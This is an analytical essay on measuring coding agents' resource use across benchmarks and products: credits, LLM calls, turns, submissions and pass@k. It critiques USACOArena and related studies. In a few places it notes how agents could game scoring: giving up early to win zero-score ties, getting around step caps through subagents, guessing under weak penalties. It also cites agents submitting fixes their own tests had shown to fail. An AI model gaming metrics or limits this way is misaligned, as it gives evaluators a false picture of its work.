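Gemini's 13.76 million credits included about 2,500 for hints and 4,100 for penalties. Almost all the rest was inference. The published breakdown has no column for tests, but even a hundred tests would use only 1,000 credits. For the two leading models, consumed credit therefore in practice measures tokens weighted by price. Gemini and GPT-5-Codex had the same list prices, so the gap of 9 million credits between them comes from the tokens they used.

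Some weaker models spent a noticeable amount on hints. Qwen3-235B averaged 560,200 credits per contest on them, enough for at least 373 hints even at the highest price. This conflicts with the paper's claim that agents consistently fail to buy hints when they are stuck, although the claim does fit the two leaders. The hint charge also excludes the inference credits used to read the hint.

### Penalties and guessing

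Under the rules, the penalty for wrong submissions does little to stop agents from guessing randomly, although Zhou and colleagues write that it prevents this. A correct guess earns at least one point, while a wrong guess adds 100 credits to a total that matters only when scores are tied.

Even in a tie, the penalty would rarely decide the result. If Gemini and GPT-5-Codex had tied, each with its average total, GPT-5-Codex would have needed about 90,000 more wrong submissions to lose its advantage. The standard deviation of Gemini's consumed credit was 4.3 million, about a thousand times its average penalty.

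Guessing uses far more credits on inference than on penalties. When Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini on single problems, it used 10.17 million credits on one Platinum problem and submitted 37 times without success. That is about 275,000 credits per submission, compared with a penalty of 100.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest, which inspired USACOArena, penalizes wrong submissions much more heavily. It usually adds 20 minutes to a team's time for each wrong submission to a problem the team later solves, in a five-hour contest. The same fraction of USACOArena's limit would be 1.3 million credits.

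The penalty could still affect agents through the wording of the prompt, which describes it as "100 points". A perfect score is only 54, so a model might mistake the penalty for a disastrous loss of score. However, the prompt also explains that penalties affect only the tie-breaker and that solving problems is much more important than saving credit. Zhou and colleagues varied several other settings but not the penalty, so their results can't show whether it changes behavior.

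### Do the other charges matter?

Zhou and colleagues varied the charges for tests and hints, using the February 2025 contest. The table shows scores averaged over five runs for the standard charges and three runs for each alternative.

| Charges | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| Free tests | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Tests at 1,000 credits | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Free hints | 12.0 | 3.7 |
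| Expensive hints | 13.0 | 3.7 |

Gemini stayed ahead of GPT-5-Codex, and both stayed ahead of the other six models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects the models' abilities and does not depend on arbitrary prices.

The comparison with the standard charges is hard to trust because GPT-5-Codex's score fell by more than half in all four alternatives, whether the charge went up or down. If the charges were responsible, free hints and expensive hints should not have had the same effect. Chance or some other difference between the two sets of runs is a more likely explanation. Comparing the free and expensive settings is safer, and their scores differ by no more than 1.4 points.

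Such small charges should produce only small differences. An agent that ran 50 tests at 1,000 credits each would spend 50,000 credits, or 0.25% of its limit. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the charges for tests and hints hardly affect the order of the top two models. It can't show whether the order would hold if the rate for inference, which uses nearly all the credits, changed. Halving the credit limit is nearly equivalent to doubling that rate, and it lowered Gemini's score from 13.2 to 8.3.

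### What a single total gains and loses

A single budget is harder to get around than a limit on one resource. An agent limited only in calls can write longer replies, and one limited only in tokens can run unlimited tests. A shared unit also lets an agent weigh one action against another. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 abstract gives the example of deciding whether a second attempt is worth 15% of the remaining budget. The agent can make that comparison during the contest because the server reports the agent's consumed credit on every turn.

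The disadvantage of a combined credit total is that it depends on prices as well as the agent's behavior. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher average score than DeepSeek-V3 but a worse average rank, probably because of ties. Both models often scored zero, and when two agents both score zero, the one that used fewer credits ranks higher. An agent could therefore improve its rank by giving up early.

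Claude's prices were 11 to 14 times DeepSeek's. If inference credits are proportional to price, Claude's 1.28 million credits would fall to between 94,000 and 115,000 at DeepSeek's prices, well below the 194,000 that DeepSeek-V3 used on average. The estimate is a range because the paper doesn't separate input from output tokens. At those prices, Claude would probably have won many of the ties it lost, with the same replies and token counts.

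If a provider doubles a model's price, the model can use only half as many tokens before its USACOArena run ends. A price increase can therefore lower an agent's score as well as its rank among tied agents.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, avoid this problem by separating the budget from the cost. They studied mainly web search agents and limited the number of times an agent could use each tool. After the run, they calculated a unified cost:

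C_unified = C_token + Σ c_i · P_i

Here C_token is the total price of all tokens, with cached tokens charged at a lower rate, c_i is the number of calls to tool i, and P_i is the price of one such call. A change in prices alters this cost but not when a run must stop. Liu and colleagues chose a limit on tool calls partly because an accurate token budget is hard to set in advance for a task with many steps.

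Tools account for a larger share of the cost in their study. They charged $0.001 for each search or page visit, an average based on their own experiments. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, their basic agent made 15.6 calls and cost 9.9 cents per question. Tools made up about 16% of that cost, compared with about 9% for their most elaborate agent. Changing the tool price would noticeably change their totals, whereas doubling the price of a test in USACOArena would not.

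Liu and colleagues also tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 tool calls per task. When they told Gemini 3 Flash how much of its budget remained, it solved 55.4% of the tasks instead of 36.8%. The average token cost rose only slightly, from 18.5 to 18.9 cents. This suggests that an agent can benefit from seeing its budget even when the budget covers only one kind of action.

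### Credits in coding products

Companies that sell coding agents also use credits, but mostly as a unit for billing tokens. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used to count "premium requests", so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same (GitHub, 2026). Since 1 June 2026, Copilot has charged for input, output and cached tokens at each model's listed rates.

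GitHub's *How model pricing works* defines one AI credit as $0.01, but the number of credits needed for the same work can change. When Gemini 4 Carbon's promotional price ended on 1 December 2026, its rates for input, cached input and output all doubled. A task that used 40 credits the day before would then use 80. Subscribers on paid plans can also get 10% off model costs by letting Copilot choose the model, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*.

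A subscriber's cost per credit also depends on the plan. Copilot Pro costs $10 a month and includes 1,500 credits, worth $15 at the fixed rate. A third of them belong to a "flex allotment" that GitHub can adjust as model prices and efficiency change.

OpenAI's credits are worth more. Its rate card for business customers lists GPT-6 Sol in Codex at 50 credits per million input tokens, 5 for cached input and 250 for output. GitHub lists the same model at $2, $0.20 and $10, and at those prices one OpenAI credit is worth about 4 cents. GitHub also charges for cache writes with this model, while Codex does not.

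The 40-call run shows how little the word "credit" means without a definition. With GPT-6 Sol, the same 1.39 million tokens give these totals:

| Unit | Credits for the run |
|---|---|
| GitHub AI credits | 59, or 62 with cache writes |
| OpenAI credits in Codex | 15 |
| OpenAI credits in Codex's Fast mode | 29 |
| USACOArena credits, at a millionth of a dollar and without a caching discount | 2.94 million |

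OpenAI's rate card charges credits per message for some uses and per token for others. A chat message to GPT-6 Sol costs 10 credits however long the model reasons. In Codex, 10 credits would buy 40,000 output tokens.

These products rarely charge for time as USACOArena's formula does. OpenAI charges more for speed, usually twice the standard rate for Fast mode and six times for Ultrafast. An agent can therefore finish sooner but use more credits for the same tokens, whereas a positive α in USACOArena's formula would reward it for the shorter time. GitHub bills some computing time separately. A Copilot code review uses AI credits for tokens and GitHub Actions minutes, the company's unit for running automated jobs. GitHub estimates that a review at the middle effort level averages $1.50, excluding those minutes.

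The coding agent Devin comes closer to USACOArena's approach. Its documentation describes a single measure of usage that covers the agent's actions, such as planning and running code, and the time its virtual machine is in use. Machine time is typically a small fraction of the total.

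## Counting model calls, steps and turns

If evaluators count the same thing, the number of times an agent calls its model is easier to compare across providers and dates than credits or dollars, because it does not depend on prices.

A step is one LLM call, however many tool actions the reply contains. Many studies call this a turn, including *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) and *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up scientific programs. But a turn in Codex can include dozens of LLM calls.

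### One task, four counts

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a function. In its first reply, the agent asks to read three files. In its second, it starts a subagent to look for other uses of the function. The subagent makes four LLM calls, three to run one search each and one to report the results. In its third reply, the main agent edits a file and runs the tests, and in its fourth, it tells the user that the work is done.

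| Counting rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Turns as Codex defines them | 1 |
| LLM calls in the main agent's loop | 4 |
| All LLM calls, including the subagent's | 8 |
| All tool actions, including the start of the subagent | 9 |

The counting rule matters most when there is a cap. With a cap of four steps on the main loop, this agent finishes its task. If the cap also counts the subagent's calls, the run stops after the second search, before the agent has edited anything. An agent can also easily get around a cap on the main loop alone by handing work to subagents.

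### Steps in everyday use

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) records how 43 developers, most of them doing research at the University of Washington, used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. It divides each session into requests, which are tasks set by the user, and each request into steps.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2,676 | 1,589 |
| Steps | 140,338 | 216,823 |
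| Tool calls | 142,388 | 290,122 |
| Tool calls per step | 1.01 | 1.34 |

Codex took 1.5 times as many steps as Claude Code but made twice as many tool calls, so the size of the gap depends on the unit. Tool design also affects the count. About 63,000 of Codex's tool calls were to write_stdin, which can wait for an earlier command to finish or interrupt it. A slow test suite can therefore add steps to a Codex run without the agent doing any more work.

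The trace also contains 1,155 tool calls that started a subagent in Claude Code and 230 in Codex. Each counts as one tool call, no matter how many LLM calls the subagent made.

The average request took 8.8 steps, but the median request took about two. One request in ten had at least 20 steps that followed a tool result, and one in a hundred had at least 86. A few long requests therefore raise the average far above what a user would normally see.

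### Waiting and repetition

Step counts help explain how long users wait. In the trace, the model took an average of 11.5 seconds per step. Codex needed about three seconds of that before it began to write, a delay that adds up to about two minutes over 40 steps. An agent that reads four files in one reply, rather than one file per reply, avoids three of these delays.

However, the number of steps is a weak guide to the total wait, because a few slow tool calls account for much of it. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute took up 85% of all tool time. A run with a single 20-minute build can last longer than one with 50 quick steps.

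An unusually high count can also be a sign that an agent is stuck, but the evaluator has to look at the agent's actions to confirm it. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues classify a run as looping if the agent makes an identical tool call at least ten times in a row. They tested Trae agent and Mini-SWE-agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a cap of 200 turns.

In some experiments, the harness deleted tool results before the model could read them. When it also deleted the model's reasoning and tool calls, in every run Trae agent requested the same directory listing until it reached the 200-turn cap. When the harness deleted only the tool results, Mini-SWE-agent reached the cap in 41 runs, but 36% of its calls in those runs read new content and only 7% reread old content. A table of turn counts would show 200 for all these runs, although only Trae agent was looping.

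Repeated edits are harder to detect because each one may be different. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 agent runs with the correct fixes. The runs covered seven models and three harnesses. In one harness, SWE-agent, 914 runs failed even though the agent had edited the right functions. In 266 of these, the agent had tried at least three times to edit the file that needed fixing, but its final patch contained none of those edits.

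In five other runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference fix and later destroyed it. Kim and colleagues ran the official tests on the five lost fixes, and all of them passed. Stopping these runs earlier would have saved money and solved the task.

### Why steps don't measure cost

Because input grows with each call, a late step usually costs more than an early one. In the University of Washington trace, a quarter of Claude Code's steps read fewer than 60,000 tokens from the cache, while a tenth read more than 467,000. At the trace's price for Claude Opus, reading 60,000 tokens costs 3 cents and reading 467,000 costs 23 cents.

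Steps that miss the cache can cost much more. In 1% of Claude Code steps, the model processed at least 232,000 tokens that were new or no longer in the cache, which costs at least $1.45 at the Opus rate for cache writes. Most cache misses came when a user returned after a pause, so a benchmark that runs without pauses will contain fewer of these expensive steps.

Models also differ in how much they read and write per step. Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, ran Trae agent with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, at first without a turn limit. Dividing their token totals by the number of turns gives these averages:

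| Model | Turns | Input tokens per turn | Output tokens per turn | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5,704 | 32,600 | 316 | $585 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3,925 | 61,100 | 1,104 | $408 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,641 | 28,200 | 84 | $322 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 took almost the same number of turns, but Claude cost 82% more, mostly because of its higher prices. Gemini took 31% fewer turns than Claude but processed 29% more input in total.

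At Gao and Peng's prices, at least $343 of the $408 spent on Gemini went on input, because its output would have cost only $65 even at the higher of its two output rates. These figures don't support their claim that Gemini's high cost came mainly from its long reasoning, which counts as output.

### Limiting the number of turns

Gao and Peng then tested whether turn limits could lower the cost. They set each model's limits from its own unlimited runs. For example, the 75th-percentile limit, within which three-quarters of those runs had finished, was about 64 turns for Claude, 45 for Gemini and 66 for GPT-4.1. After every tool result, the agent received a reminder of how many turns it had left.

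The table shows the share of tasks solved and the change in total cost compared with no limit.

| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| 75th percentile | 71%, cost −24% | 65%, cost −68% | 57%, cost −38% |
| 50th percentile | 63%, cost −34% | 52%, cost −80% | 57%, cost −49% |
| 25th percentile | 60%, cost −47% | 26%, cost −87% | 49%, cost −63% |

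They recommend the 75th percentile, where the savings were large and the losses small. Gemini solved two more tasks than before, which they take as a sign that mild pressure can help, but chance explains the gain equally well. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues ran an unchanged Mini-SWE-agent five times on 100 tasks from the same benchmark, it solved between 71 and 76 of them each time.

With the limit, Gemini's cost fell by 68% although its turns fell by only 28%. Part of the reason is that Google doubles the input rate for prompts longer than 200,000 tokens. Gemini's cost without the limit is too high to have come from the lower rates alone, but its cost with the limit matches those rates to the cent, so the limit seems to have eliminated all calls with prompts over 200,000 tokens. Gao and Peng also charged the full price for repeated input, and a caching discount would make the dollar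 savings smaller.

The reminders seem to matter too, although the evidence is indirect. Gao and Peng did not run agents with a limit but no reminders, so they estimated the result from the unlimited runs, counting a solved task as a failure if it had taken more turns than the limit allowed. By this estimate, with the limit at the 75th percentile, Claude would have solved 63% of tasks without reminders, compared with 71% with them. With the limit at the 25th percentile, it would have solved 24% without reminders, compared with 60% with them.

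This method probably exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that an agent has nothing to submit when its turns run out. The agent may already have a working fix and still be testing it. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues count such a run as solved, so a cap of the same length is less severe under their rule than under Gao and Peng's.

Gao and Peng also tried giving agents a low turn limit and extending it once if the agents reached it. With Claude, for instance, the agent started with 44 turns and could receive eight more. Compared with a fixed limit equal to the extended one, this lowered costs by 6% to 24%, and the change in solved tasks ranged from one fewer to three more. The smallest saving given in the abstract is 12%, but the saving with Gemini was only 6% when its limit rose from the 25th to the 50th percentile.

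The savings probably came from agents working faster when they believed they had fewer turns left, since the two systems showed them different numbers of remaining turns. The paper's explanation is that a fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks, but agents could stop early under either system, and the maximum was the same.

### When removing text adds turns

Developers can also try to save money by making each turn smaller. In an experiment from *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%. Agarwal and colleagues, who cite the experiment, say this happened because the agent took extra turns to diagnose problems and reread what was missing. The original paper is more cautious about the cause.

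One study compared plain Claude Code with three add-ons that reduce the text sent to the model. Each version made 712 runs across 103 tasks. The runs started from identical copies of the code and took place in random order.

| Version | Average turns | Change in billed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 4.46 | – |
| RTK | 4.32 | −2.7% |
| RTK-ML | 4.69 | +6.8% |
| Headroom | 4.20 | +48.4% |

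RTK-ML, the version that removed 38.4% of tool output, could save little because tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost. The saving would be about 1.3% if nothing else changed, but the agent took 5% more turns. In an earlier part of the experiment, agents with RTK-ML made their first edit almost one turn later than agents without it and went back to searching more often after an edit.

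Extra turns are therefore a plausible cause of the higher bill, but *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* reports only an association between the two. The share of tool output removed also varied widely between tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 87 of 100 tasks lost less than 0.1% of their tool output, and costs did not reliably rise more in the tasks that lost more.

Turn counts also vary a great deal by chance. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found that the same task with the same setup could take 7 to 18 turns. A handful of runs would not reveal an average difference as small as the 0.23 turns between RTK-ML and plain Claude Code.

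Turns are an unreliable measure of cost. Headroom had the fewest turns but by far the highest bill. By the first edit, its median run had read 49% more tokens from the cache than a run of Claude Code alone.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues provide better evidence that missing text causes extra work, because they deleted old tool results at random. Agents reread the deleted results 1.5 to 5 times as often as the results that remained. When the harness deleted every tool result older than two turns, Trae agent's median run took 73% more turns. It solved 70 tasks, compared with an average of 74.6 without deletion, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the effect was therefore on the number of turns, which an evaluation that reported only success would have missed.

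They also estimated the cost of 42 combinations of agent and deletion method that left the latest two turns intact. If all input cost the same, 26 of these would have been cheaper than leaving the conversation alone, but none would have been with a discount for cached input. Deleting old messages adds turns, and it also loses the caching discount on everything after the deletion. RTK-ML avoids losing the discount by shortening tool output before the model first reads it, so its higher bill must have another cause.

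## Counting submissions

A coding agent can make dozens of LLM calls and submit only one solution. To interpret a submission count, a reader needs to know what the grader sent back and whether the agent could try again.

### Submissions, tests, candidates and attempts

Suppose an agent in a programming contest writes three versions of a program. It runs each on the example from the problem statement, discards the two that fail and sends the third to the grader, which rejects it. The agent then corrects a loop and sends the new version, which passes. The evaluator restarts the agent with no memory of this work, and the agent gives up before writing any code.

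| Unit | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidate | A version of the solution, whether or not the agent sends it | 4 |
| Local test | A run of the agent's code on tests it can see | 3 |
| Submission | A solution sent to the official grader | 2 |
| Independent attempt | A fresh start with no memory of earlier work | 2 |

The grader usually has hidden tests, so a program can pass every local test and still fail. Agents also submit work that their own tests have shown to be faulty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) sampled 300 failed submissions from five models, all of a kind it calls "silent misses". At least 43 of them (14.3%) failed a test in grading that had already appeared in the agent's own test output, where the last mention of it reported a failure. The true share is probably higher, because many agents print only a summary of their test results.

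A submission does not show that the agent has solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,750 runs by four models, in which one model submitted an answer in every one of its runs but solved only 44% of the tasks.

A submission count can also leave out much of a system's work. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, allows 50 submissions per problem. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the 2026 problems under this limit. In one setup, the model wrote 50 candidates for each program it needed, and a reviewing model called Arbiter looked for faults before anything went to the grader. In the other, the model started ten solutions per problem and revised each one using the grader's results, with up to five submissions per solution.

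The expected score was 385 points with Arbiter and 335 with the grader's feedback, and the gold-medal threshold was 361. The two setups used different amounts of computation, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the reviewer alone. The comparison does show that systems with the same submission limit can differ greatly in how much work they do before submitting.

### What the grader returns

An agent gets no feedback from the grader on SWE-bench Verified, but in USACOArena it learns the result of each submission. Deng and colleagues note that contest graders usually return a verdict or a score without the input that caused the failure. A verdict can still be useful, because the agent can respond to "time limit exceeded" by looking for a faster method and to "wrong answer" by checking its logic for errors.

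*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates feedback from final grading. Each agent rebuilds a part that the evaluators deleted from published research software. It has five hours and can submit any number of patches, each scored on a set of development tests. It then names one patch as final, and the grader runs only that patch on a larger set of tests that includes cases the agent has never seen. An agent that submits more patches therefore gets more feedback, but it still has only one chance to pass.

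When any submission can count as the final answer, resubmitting gives the agent more chances and lets it learn something from each failure. An experiment by Deng and colleagues helps separate these two effects. Two models revised faulty programs up to eight times, either with no feedback or with the grader's verdict and score. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the 12 hardest problems.

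| Condition | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, last revision only | 21.8 | 5.8 |
| No feedback, best of eight submissions | 28.5 | 16.6 |
| Grader feedback, best of eight submissions | 35.5 | 17.4 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, about half of the gain came from keeping the best of eight submissions and half from the grader's feedback. For Qwen, almost all of the gain came from keeping the best submission. Counting only the best submission can therefore make a benchmark score much higher even if the feedback doesn't help the model.

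The method used to produce submissions can greatly change a model's score. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) describes a model that scored 291 points on the IOI 2025 problems. The same model scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438, with a method that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions. Comparing the 468 with another model's single-submission score would mix differences between the models with the benefit of the method.

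### n@k and pass@k

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" (2022) introduced n@k, the share of problems a system solves when it generates k candidate programs and submits at most n of them. The measure counts candidates and submissions separately because AlphaCode generated far more programs than it submitted. It generated up to a million per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by their behavior on further inputs, and typically submitted ten.

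The related measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k independent candidates is correct. It equals k@k because the grader checks every candidate. The gap between 1@k and pass@k is how often a system has a correct program among its candidates but submits an incorrect one.

Deng and colleagues provide figures for such a comparison on LiveCodeBench, with 64 candidates per problem from a Qwen3 model. Submitting a random candidate solved 66.2% of problems (the model's 1@1). When Arbiter reviewed each candidate once and chose one to submit, the score rose to 82.6% (1@64). A perfect choice would have reached 86.3% (pass@64). Arbiter therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain with a single submission per problem.

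An evaluator who has more than k attempts at a problem can estimate pass@k from all of them. If c of m attempts passed, the chance that a random group of k contains at least one success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With ten attempts, three of them successful, the estimate for pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53.3%.

Each of an agent's k candidates is usually the result of a complete run. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave each agent four independent attempts at 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing security flaws.

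| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 |

GPT-6 Astra scores higher than DeepSeek on pass@1 but lower on pass@4. Astra usually either passed a task on all four attempts or failed it on all four, so extra attempts added little to its score.

Pass@4 can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. If Claude had a 67.1% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its pass@4 would be 98.8%. The actual figure is almost 20 points lower because the tasks differ in difficulty, and Claude failed 52 of them on every attempt.

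*ICPC-Eval*, a benchmark used in *CP-Agent* (2026), accounts for repeated submissions with Refine@K, the share of problems for which a model passes the hidden grader within K rounds of answering and revising. The results table in *CP-Agent* also lists pass@1 on another benchmark, so readers need the column headings to see that the Refine@K score allows five submissions and pass@1 allows one.

### Three attempts or three submissions

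Pass@3 and success within three submissions can look alike, because both give the agent three chances. However, independent attempts have the same chance of success each time, whereas feedback changes the chance from one submission to the next. If p_i is the chance that submission i passes after all earlier ones have failed, the chance of success within k submissions is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k)

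Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on its first submission.

| Design | Chance on each try | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One submission | 30% | 30.0% |
| Three independent attempts | 30%, 30%, 30% | 65.7% |
| Three submissions, feedback helps | 30%, 50%, 50% | 82.5% |
| Three submissions, agent is stuck | 30%, 10%, 10% | 43.3% |

Feedback doesn't guarantee a better result than starting again, because an agent that has chosen the wrong algorithm may keep repairing it, while a fresh attempt might begin with a better one.

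In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 14 open-ended tasks, with a grader that returned a score and feedback on individual test cases. Early in a session, several agents improved faster than independent sampling would in theory, but by the largest budgets, up to 100 million tokens, all four improved more slowly. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions of 33 million tokens did better than one of 100 million or ten of 10 million. One explanation Liu and colleagues propose is that an agent commits early to an approach and becomes less able to abandon it over time.

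### Penalties and precision

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) ranks teams that solve the same number of problems by total time. It usually adds 20 minutes for each rejected submission to a problem that the team eventually solves, so a team that solves a problem after 90 minutes and two rejections has a time of 130 minutes for it. USACOArena's penalty is much smaller, but it also applies to problems that the agent never solves.

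Zhou and colleagues use three ratios to describe how an agent submits:

- Submission precision is the number of accepted submissions divided by all submissions.
- Problem solve rate is the number of solved problems divided by all attempted problems.
- First-submit accuracy is the number of problems solved with the first submission divided by all solved problems.

Their records of Gemini 2.5 Pro working on 48 problems, one at a time, show how much these ratios can differ. Gemini solved 33 problems, 14 of them with its first submission, and made 677 submissions in total. Its submission precision was therefore 4.9%, its solve rate 68.8% and its first-submit accuracy 42.4%.

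The low precision comes mostly from the 15 problems that Gemini never solved, on which it made 545 submissions. If it had skipped them and submitted the same programs for the other 33, its precision would have been 25% and its solve rate 100%. Both ratios therefore depend heavily on which problems an agent attempts. First-submit accuracy would not change because it counts only solved problems, so an agent that solves one problem on the first try and fails the other 11 scores 100%.

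### Aggressive and conservative agents

The two leading agents in USACOArena's main comparison had very different records.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| Highest score | 19 | 29 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 3 |
| Share of contests in which it ranked first | 70% | 30% |
| Wrong submissions per contest | About 41 | About 3 |

The last row shows each agent's average penalty credits divided by 100, the charge per wrong submission. Gemini also attempted more problems, while GPT-5-Codex had near-perfect first-submit accuracy and solve rate. Zhou and colleagues call Gemini's strategy aggressive and GPT-5-Codex's conservative. They argue that GPT-5-Codex is more capable, as its highest score suggests, and that Gemini wins by trying more problems.

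One reason to doubt this reading is that an aggressive strategy normally involves risk, but wrong submissions carry almost no penalty in USACOArena. Submitting often is therefore a sensible response to the rules.

A high submission count doesn't mean that an agent explored widely. When Gemini worked on problems one at a time, it made a median of 38 submissions on problems it didn't solve and two on problems it solved. Its 41 wrong submissions per contest could therefore come largely from getting stuck on one problem.

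A model can score poorly whether it makes many wrong submissions or few. GLM-4.5 averaged about 227 wrong submissions per contest, over five times as many as Gemini, and scored 2.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 11 and scored 0.4.

Three explanations fit GPT-5-Codex's low submission count. It may have written correct programs the first time, avoided problems it was unsure about, or stopped while it could still have scored. It used less than a quarter of its credit limit on average, which suggests it often stopped by choice. That could reflect excessive caution or a correct judgment that the remaining problems were too hard.

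The highest scores don't settle the question, because the gap between 29 and 19 is ten points, the value of a single Platinum problem, and a maximum depends on one unusually good run. A better test would be to run GPT-5-Codex alone on all 48 problems, as Zhou and colleagues did with Gemini. If it solved many problems it had skipped in the contests, caution would be the better explanation.

The researchers tested whether instructions could change an agent's strategy. A prompt that encouraged aggressive play raised Gemini's score from 13.2 to 14.7, and they conclude that the profiles are intrinsic to the models. But they already considered Gemini aggressive, so the same prompt would be more informative with GPT-5-Codex, which supposedly held back.

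### GPT-5 against GPT-5-Codex

Zhou and colleagues also ran three matches between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, its version specialized for code, on the problems of the 2025 US Open.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 3 | 0 |
| Average score | 20.3 | 8.0 |
| Average consumed credit | 14 million | 8 million |
| Problems attempted | 26 | 16 |
| Submission precision | 12.9% | 68.2% |

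GPT-5 made nearly eight submissions for each accepted one. GPT-5-Codex made about 1.5, but it lost every match and used more credit per point.

The numbers of attempted problems must be totals for the three matches, because each match has only 12 problems. If precision is also calculated from totals, only 15 accepted submissions out of 22 fits GPT-5-Codex's record, and it would have solved 15 of the 16 problems it attempted.

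The scores suggest that these were mostly easy problems. GPT-5-Codex earned 24 points from 15 solved problems, which is possible only if at most one was Gold and none was Platinum. GPT-5 earned 61 points, at least 34 of them on Gold and Platinum problems, because all the Bronze and Silver problems in three matches are worth only 27 points together. The gap in precision therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the problems each agent attempted.

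Zhou and colleagues suggest that specializing the model for code made it more reliable but less likely to attempt uncertain problems. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the model were just worse at hard contest problems.

GPT-5-Codex's precision also varied, falling from 68.2% in the first set of matches to 44.4% in a second set on the same problems, against an agent that used the Codex CLI harness. In the second set, GPT-5-Codex's average score was 5, while the harness-based agent averaged 9.5 with a precision of 52.4%. The paper reports three matches here too, but three whole-number scores can't average exactly 9.5, so this comparison may include only two. The drop in GPT-5-Codex's precision is a reason not to treat precision from a few matches as a fixed trait.

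### Counts for newer models

The models in USACOArena date from 2025, and few comparable submission counts exist for newer models. Many benchmarks from 2026 set a fixed number of attempts, so the count doesn't reflect an agent's choices. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, for example, gave every agent four attempts.

*CP-Agent* comes closer by reporting the average number of refinement turns on *ICPC-Eval* for several models, including Gemini 3 Pro. But the five-round limit would cut off long series of failures like those that made up most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's submissions in the single-problem runs.

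Longer sessions can capture a series of submissions, but the instructions may determine how many there are. In their study of long sessions, Liu and colleagues logged every submission with a timestamp. They also told agents to submit early and often, starting with a simple brute-force solution, and resumed any agent that stopped with budget left. A high count in those logs is partly due to agents following that instruction, and the logs don't show when an agent would have stopped for good because stopped agents were resumed.

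## How much models differ on the same tasks

A model must solve an easy Bronze problem before it can enter a USACOArena contest. All eight models did so for the December 2024 contest, so their success rates were the same, but Zhou and colleagues reported that the models' resource use differed greatly.

| Model | Consumed credit | LLM calls | Submissions | Credit per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 7,725 | 2 | 1 | 3,900 |
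| GPT-5-Codex | 26,986 | 3 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57,405 | 3 | 2 | 19,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69,514 | 19 | 7 | 3,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 373,173 | 3 | 2 | 124,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 449,065 | 35 | 17 | 12,800 |
| Qwen3-235B | 495,102 | 49 | 7 | 10,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 536,880 | 130 | 47 | 4,100 |

The models rank differently on credit, calls and submissions. Gemini used the fourth-most credit, but only GLM-4.5 made fewer calls. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 made the same number of submissions, but Qwen used seven times as much credit.

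Most consumed credit comes from inference, so it is roughly the product of three factors:

consumed credit ≈ calls × tokens per call × price per token

A count of calls leaves out the other two factors. A count of submissions also leaves out every call in which the agent did not send a solution to the grader.

Gemini and GPT-5-Codex each made three calls at the same list price, so the 14-fold gap in their credit use must come almost entirely from tokens per call. If a credit is a millionth of a dollar, as estimated earlier, the gap corresponds to 277,000 extra input tokens or 35,000 extra output tokens for Gemini. Three calls about a short problem are unlikely to contain that much extra input, so Gemini probably generated much more reasoning.

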